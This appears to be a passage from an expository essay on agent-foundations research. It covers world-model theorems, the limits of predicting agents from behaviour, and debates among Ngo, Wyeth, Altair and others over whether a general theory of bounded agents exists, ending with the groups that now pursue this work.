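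Information that an observer can recover from an agent is also different from a model that the agent has. The procedure extracts the probabilities from the agent's policy, which is its responses to every possible history and goal. A big enough lookup table could supply those responses, and the procedure would recover a world model from the table. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model for planning or anything else.

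Even an agent that plans may not have a separate world model. A commenter on Wentworth's post described an agent that repeatedly samples possible world models, scores each by how well it fits the evidence, and adjusts its plan slightly to do better under that model, giving more weight to models with higher scores. It usually needs more computation than an agent that first works out what to believe, but it eventually reaches the same plan. Nothing in its memory ever represents its overall beliefs.

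The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from reacting to it directly. The result about immediate goals partly supports Brooks, since an agent that can always observe the world again and only needs to get its next step right has little use for a model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, reconcile such systems with Conant and Ashby's claim by treating the model as an observer's interpretation of the system. They prove that whenever a system keeps itself or its surroundings within acceptable limits, an observer can describe it as having beliefs that it updates as new input arrives. Another observer may attribute different beliefs to it, and the beliefs may be trivial. For example, a regulator with only one internal state would have one unchanging belief, that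 the world is in some state it can cope with.

The theorems therefore give good reason to look for world models in brains, but they don't establish that brains contain them. The rats that approached the salt lever as soon as they craved salt showed a flexibility that a learner with one fixed set of values could not. But Millidge and colleagues explained such behaviour without a model of what leads to what, using a separate set of values for each kind of reward. Success at long tasks that an animal has never been rewarded for would be better evidence of a world model, and people routinely succeed at such tasks.

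### Predicting an agent in a new environment

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that watching an agent may not reveal what it will do when circumstances change, even if it has a world model and always chooses the best action according to that model. They assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of each of its decisions in the environment where we observe it.

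Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure also affects how patients do, and two patients in five have naturally good blood pressure. The AI then has to choose for patients who all take a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues describe two models that the AI might have, which agree exactly about the original patients. The table gives the share of patients who do well.

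| Treatment | Original patients, both models | Patients on the second drug, model 1 | Patients on the second drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

An AI with either model gives the original patients treatment B. It gives the new patients B if it has the first model and A if it has the second. The original data can't distinguish the models, because nobody has seen how the other three patients in five would respond if their blood pressure were good.

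Without data, the AI's estimate of B's advantage over A could be anywhere from −100 to +100 percentage points. Across all the models that fit the data, it lies between −40 and +80. Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition for when an observer can rule out a decision, which is easier to meet if the new circumstances were already common in the old environment. They also prove that an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether an AI believes its decisions are fair or harmful.

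This is compatible with the world-model theorem. The procedure recovers how often one state follows another, but not which of two things that change together causes the other. An agent can achieve new goals in a familiar environment without this causal knowledge, but may need it when the environment changes.

### Beliefs, goals and search

The world model is the only one of the three parts Altair lists that is supported by theorems of any strength, and each theorem depends on demanding assumptions. Wentworth's repaired theorem requires the smallest possible memory, and the theorem about general agents requires a fully visible world.

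No comparable result exists for values. In the procedure with the switch, the observer sets the goals and infers the probabilities. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers an agent's goal from its policy and a world model, but Richens and colleagues note that it can fully determine the goal only if the observer knows the best policy in several environments. The coherence theorems assign a utility function to a consistent agent, but the agent need not contain anything that represents that function. Wentworth does not count such results as progress on the problem, because they concern only behaviour.

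No theorem shows that competent agents must contain a search process, either. Wentworth defines a search process as a part of the agent that takes in any of a wide range of goals, returns a plan, and doesn't otherwise interact with the rest of the agent. Richens and colleagues' agents take in goals and produce actions, but that describes the whole agent, not a part of it. The commenter who mixed modelling with planning suggested that it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient agents keep the two separate. No one has done so, and Altair considers the whole problem too loosely stated to be even a conjecture. Altair would be equally excited by a disproof, which would have to describe a policy that performs robustly well but has nothing like the internal structure of an agent.

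## Whether a general theory of bounded agents exists to be found

Theorists have proved little about what must be inside a competent agent. The right theory may still be undiscovered, or it may not exist. Demski and Garrabrant felt they understood how AIXI works, and wrote in *Embedded Agency* that they wanted to understand Emmy, the agent inside her world, equally well. Cole Wyeth doubts that anyone will find a theory of bounded agents as clean as the theory of AIXI, while Richard Ngo expects that someone will.

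### Agency as physics or as biology

According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate, Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018 for the view that intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, but there is no such short formula for fitness, which depends on an organism's whole body, genes and surroundings. Ngo doubted the view then, but in a 2025 comment on Alex Altair's essay *Agent foundations* reported having moved very close to it. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo now holds that the principles of agency are the same at every scale, so evidence from economics and politics can help with technical research on AI.

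Wyeth's position is close to the one Ngo abandoned. In *We are confused about agency* (February 2026), Wyeth objected to the claim in the title, which is common among researchers in MIRI's tradition and which they often offer as a reason to delay AI. Being confused is worse than being uncertain, because it means lacking even the right concepts. Wyeth was about 65% confident that this description is wrong. Statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory already describe agency, and they share tools such as probability.

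He compared agency to biological life. Living things share evolution, DNA and the limits set by thermodynamics, but they survive by many different mechanisms. He thinks agents likewise solve common problems in similar ways and face common limits, without all working alike.

Ngo replied that the refrain is really a complaint about expected utility maximisation, whose anomalies are clues to a better paradigm. He argued that physicists before Einstein could have defended their ideas of space and time by pointing to all the accurate predictions that relied on them, and they would have been wrong. Wyeth answered that Einstein began with a specific problem, the constant speed of light, and that progress outside physics rarely consists of one elegant theory replacing another. He thought expected utility works quite well for ideal agents, and that different theories may suit different aspects of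 bounded ones. Ngo agreed that they differ over whether a clean theory of bounded agents exists.

Another commenter drew an analogy with physics, where new theories contain old ones. At 60% of the speed of light, relativity gives an object 25% more momentum than Newton's formula does. At the speed of the Earth in its orbit, the two differ by about five parts in a billion. Similarly, the commenter argued, a theory of agents with a bound b should turn into the theory of unbounded agents as b is lifted. Wyeth replied that a clean bounded theory would have to do this, but that it doesn't follow that there is one.

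Requiring a theory of bounded agents to match the ideal agent's choices when resources are large enough doesn't narrow the search much. Ortega and Braun's agent, which weighs the utility of a choice against the information processing it takes, and Vul and colleagues' reasoner, which decides by imagining a few cases, both meet this requirement. With fewer resources they follow different formulas, so their shared limit doesn't make them parts of one theory.

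Wyeth's intuitions from theoretical computer science also count against an elegant and complete theory. He doesn't spell them out, but the hardness results for Bayesian networks would support him. If every fast method relies on some special structure, a theory of good bounded inference may have to be a catalogue of methods and the problems they suit. He also argues that agents invent theories, so a theory of agents has to keep expanding to include whatever they invent. It is hard to say why such a theory should include Bayes' rule but not the rest of statistics.

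Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of *Logical Induction*, provisionally accepted the comparison with life but drew the opposite conclusion from it. After Linnaeus classified the species, a biologist might have thought that the field already had the concepts it needed, and would not have imagined what Darwin would add. Even in 1900, biologists did not know about the networks through which genes regulate one another. A mass of detail also does not rule out a few deep principles. A laptop's operating system needs separate code for the keyboard, the screen and the wifi, but programmers build it in orderly layers that people can understand.

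Wyeth suspects that we understand agency better than biologists understood life in 1800, though he admits he doesn't know the history well enough to be sure. The analogy supports his case less than he wants, because natural selection is an elegant theory of a very messy subject.

### Actions, policies and whole agents

In *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*, Wyeth argues that people who debate the best theory of rationality are often answering different questions. An action theory ranks the actions open to an agent whose inner workings are isolated from the world. A policy theory ranks rules for choosing actions, and allows the world to respond to the rule as well as to the actions. An agent theory ranks the things one could build, each a physical part of the world.

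Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills the closed box only for agents it expects to leave the visible $1,000, separates the three.

- By the time the agent chooses, the box is either full or empty, and taking the $1,000 adds $1,000 in both cases. An action theory that considers only what the action causes recommends taking it.
- If the predictor is reliable, an agent whose policy is to leave the $1,000 gets $1 million, and one whose policy is to take it gets $1,000. A policy theory recommends leaving it.
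- Suppose the predictor works by inspecting neurons. Two brains with the same policy might then get different predictions, so the best brain to build depends on which patterns of neurons this predictor happens to reward.

Wyeth considers AIXI arguably the general solution for actions, and says most of the practical results, including all of reinforcement learning, come from action theory. He knows of no industrial use of policy theory. One reader found policy theory less contrived than Wyeth does, because agents often deal with others who have as much computing power and can anticipate them. Embedded agency and bounded optimality belong to agent theory, for which Wyeth sees no general solution. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a formal theory in which the agent is a string of bits on a computer's tape, but Wyeth knows of no algorithms it has inspired.

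He doubts that a solution as general as AIXI is possible there, because the best thing to build depends on the details of the universe. For example, if the world is about to flood, the best thing to build may be a boat. He advises starting from action theory and correcting its assumptions where they fail.

The boat example mainly shows that "What is the best thing to build?" is too broad a question. Russell and Subramanian compare only programs for a given machine, which excludes boats. But the best program still depends on the machine and the environment, which is what worries Wyeth.

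Wyeth doesn't expect a sharp definition of an agent either. When a commenter challenged him with a list of about twenty candidates, he accepted a steered rocket, a nematode worm, an ant swarm and Amazon as agents, rejected evolution, and said that treating the United Kingdom as an agent is sometimes useful. Another commenter objected that such intuitions are hard to make rigorous, and that AI safety loses a lot without rigour. Wyeth replied that the lack of rigour matters only for safety plans that rely on a precise definition, and that he dislikes most of those plans anyway.

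### Three tests of a useful theory

The same series of posts, *Meta-theory of rationality*, takes up how elegant we should expect algorithms for intelligence to be. Elegance and usefulness can come apart. Much of reinforcement learning assumes that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Wyeth finds this model less elegant than AIXI and much more limited, but thinks it has probably been far more useful. He proposes three tests of whether a theory will be useful:

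- **Robust definitions.** Arbitrary choices in the mathematics should not matter. For example, changing the number of symbols that a Turing machine can write doesn't change what it can compute.
- **Learnable parameters.** Experience should settle whatever the theory leaves open. Suppose two learners predict heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2), but one of them starts as if it had already seen eight heads. They begin at 0.5 and 0.9. After 600 heads in 1,000 flips, they are at 0.600 and 0.603.
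- **A smooth version.** A computer should be able to improve the agent through many small adjustments, as it does when it trains a neural network.

Wyeth judges that Solomonoff's predictor passes all three. The choice of reference machine soon has little effect on its predictions, and he regards training a network to predict the next word as the smooth version. AIXI does less well because a bad reference machine can mislead it forever. Wyeth suspects that giving it long records of interaction to learn from would fix this. Game-playing programs that combine tree search with trained networks are a partial smooth version of its planning.

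Bounded optimality does badly on every test. The best program for one computer may not run on another. The agent that does best across all possible worlds may not work in ours, and Wyeth doesn't expect experience to correct this. The nearest practical method is to evolve programs in a simulated world, but the simulation never quite matches the real one, and Wyeth knows of no good smooth version.

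Some of these verdicts are open to challenge. Russell and Subramanian's looser standard, which lets a program run on a machine several times faster, allows for small differences between computers. Sterkenburg's objection also applies to the high marks for Solomonoff's predictor, because any computable predictor counts as an approximation of it given a suitable reference machine. The demand for a smooth version, which Wyeth admits is more controversial than the other two, favours theories that suit current machine learning methods. If Ngo is right that there is a better paradigm to be found, it could fail that test at first and still be true. Wyeth concedes that he may be reasoning towards the answer he wants, because he fears that AI safety can't be solved if simple theories aren't enough.

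### Research without experiments

How to look for a general theory of bounded agents depends partly on what kind of theory one expects. Mathematicians might work out the principles of agency by thought alone if it resembles computation, but if it resembles life, someone has to study the mechanisms.

Altair expects the former. *Agent foundations* (August 2025) describes a field that studies something real, agents, almost entirely through mathematics. It therefore differs both from science, which looks for theories that fit observations, and from mathematics, whose theorems need not describe anything real. Altair works by reading mathematics books, pacing around and trying to prove theorems, and compares being asked about experiments to being asked for a soldered prototype. Altair thinks researchers already have enough information about agents and need to understand it better.

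Altair offers the theory of computation as a precedent. Alan Turing worked it out in the 1930s, before anyone had built a general-purpose computer. Altair thought Turing was trying to make better computers possible, but two readers pointed out that he was solving a problem in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert. The precedent still shows that a theory can come before the machines it describes, but not that people can produce one on purpose when they need it.

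The longest reply to Altair came from an anonymous critic outside the field, who thought that most elegant mathematics never finds a use, that we hear only about the part that does, and that computation might be a rare exception. A commenter called aysja answered that most experiments lead nowhere either, and that thought experiments and mathematics gave us relativity, information theory and much else. The critic replied that these ideas were accepted only because people then tested them. That seems right, but it supports testing theories once they exist, and Altair doesn't yet have one to test. After a little over three years of work, Altair expected that it might take a few more, and aimed for a theory with testable predictions about current and near-future systems.

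Nate Showell compared the field to string theory, whose subject matter can't be reached by experiment, and asked for examples of testable predictions. Wyeth replied that he had predicted language models would do reasonably well, without further training, at predicting data drawn from Solomonoff's prior. They did. The prediction is only very loosely linked to theory, as he acknowledges, but it could have failed.

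Mateusz Bagiński raised a possibility between the two extremes, that agents are like the complex systems in biology, where a surprising observation often comes before the theory that explains it. Under Kleiber's law, for example, an animal 16 times as heavy as another uses only about 8 times as much energy. Biologists measured this long before Geoffrey West and colleagues derived it from the geometry of the networks that carry supplies around the body. If Bagiński is right, elegant laws of agency may exist but be hard to guess without observation.

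In *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* (June 2026), Ian Sperber, who had recently begun to study AI alignment, complained instead that mathematical notation can make ideas look rigorous without making them testable. The psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan's graphs and algebraic symbols had this effect, and Sperber saw a milder form of it in a series by Andrew Critch. The series starts with an employee who keeps work and private life apart, and later defines such boundaries with equations about which variables can influence which. Sperber liked the concept but doubted that it was precise enough to justify the equations.

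Readers pointed out that Sperber was accusing the field of being both too vague and too formal, and listed researchers, including Kosoy, whose work is neither literary nor loose. Others said that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that doesn't exist. The most useful response came from someone who had given a talk on the field in Tokyo. This person argued that if these theories apply to every agent, they should apply to existing language models, and asked why nobody had checked whether one of those models updates its beliefs like a logical inductor or an infra-Bayesian, since even a negative answer would be informative.

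### What AI safety needs, and who is working on it

Most of these researchers want a theory of agents because they fear powerful AI. Altair says the entire purpose of the work is to reduce this danger. Wyeth shares the fear but thinks it is a reason to pursue narrower goals. He compares making AI safe to landing people on the moon, an engineering problem that includes scientific problems. He cares most about unsolved questions of trust: how to build a powerful learner whose knowledge people can read, and what it means for a system to reliably accept correction.

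Benson-Tilsen doubts that anyone can fill those gaps separately, because a mind that can alter itself may discard the feature that made it trustworthy, and we would need a general understanding of minds to know which features last. Another commenter thought that safety research had got about as far as rocketry when Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the rocket equation, decades before anyone reached the moon. Even people who agree about the danger therefore disagree about how much theory safety requires.

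MIRI, the institute that gave the field its name, has largely stopped working on it. Wyeth noted in February 2026 that MIRI now focuses on education and communication. Abram Demski had announced his departure from the institute in August 2024, according to *Agent Foundations*, an index of posts on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place.

Smaller groups have taken up the research. Carnegie Mellon University hosts a series of conferences on it, including meetings announced for 2025 and for 2–6 March 2026. Iliad's *Announcing* described the 2026 meeting as the third in the series, planned for about 35 people, with logical induction and bounded optimality among the topics. Dovetail, a research group that studies AI agents mathematically, runs a fellowship. Altair published a report on the fellowship in March 2025, applications for another round opened that August, and fellows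 were due to present their work early in 2026.

On 22 July 2026 Wyeth and colleagues announced AIXI Labs, which aims to strengthen the technical case that superintelligence would be dangerous and to develop safeguards based on theory. The London non-profit has a core team of three: Wyeth, Marcus Hutter and Aram Ebtekar. It plans to prove safety results about variants of AIXI and then adapt the best ideas to agents built on language models. One reader worried that a working version of AIXI might itself be dangerous. The reply was that language models are already the best known approximation of AIXI, and that the group only wants a theory of what those models do.
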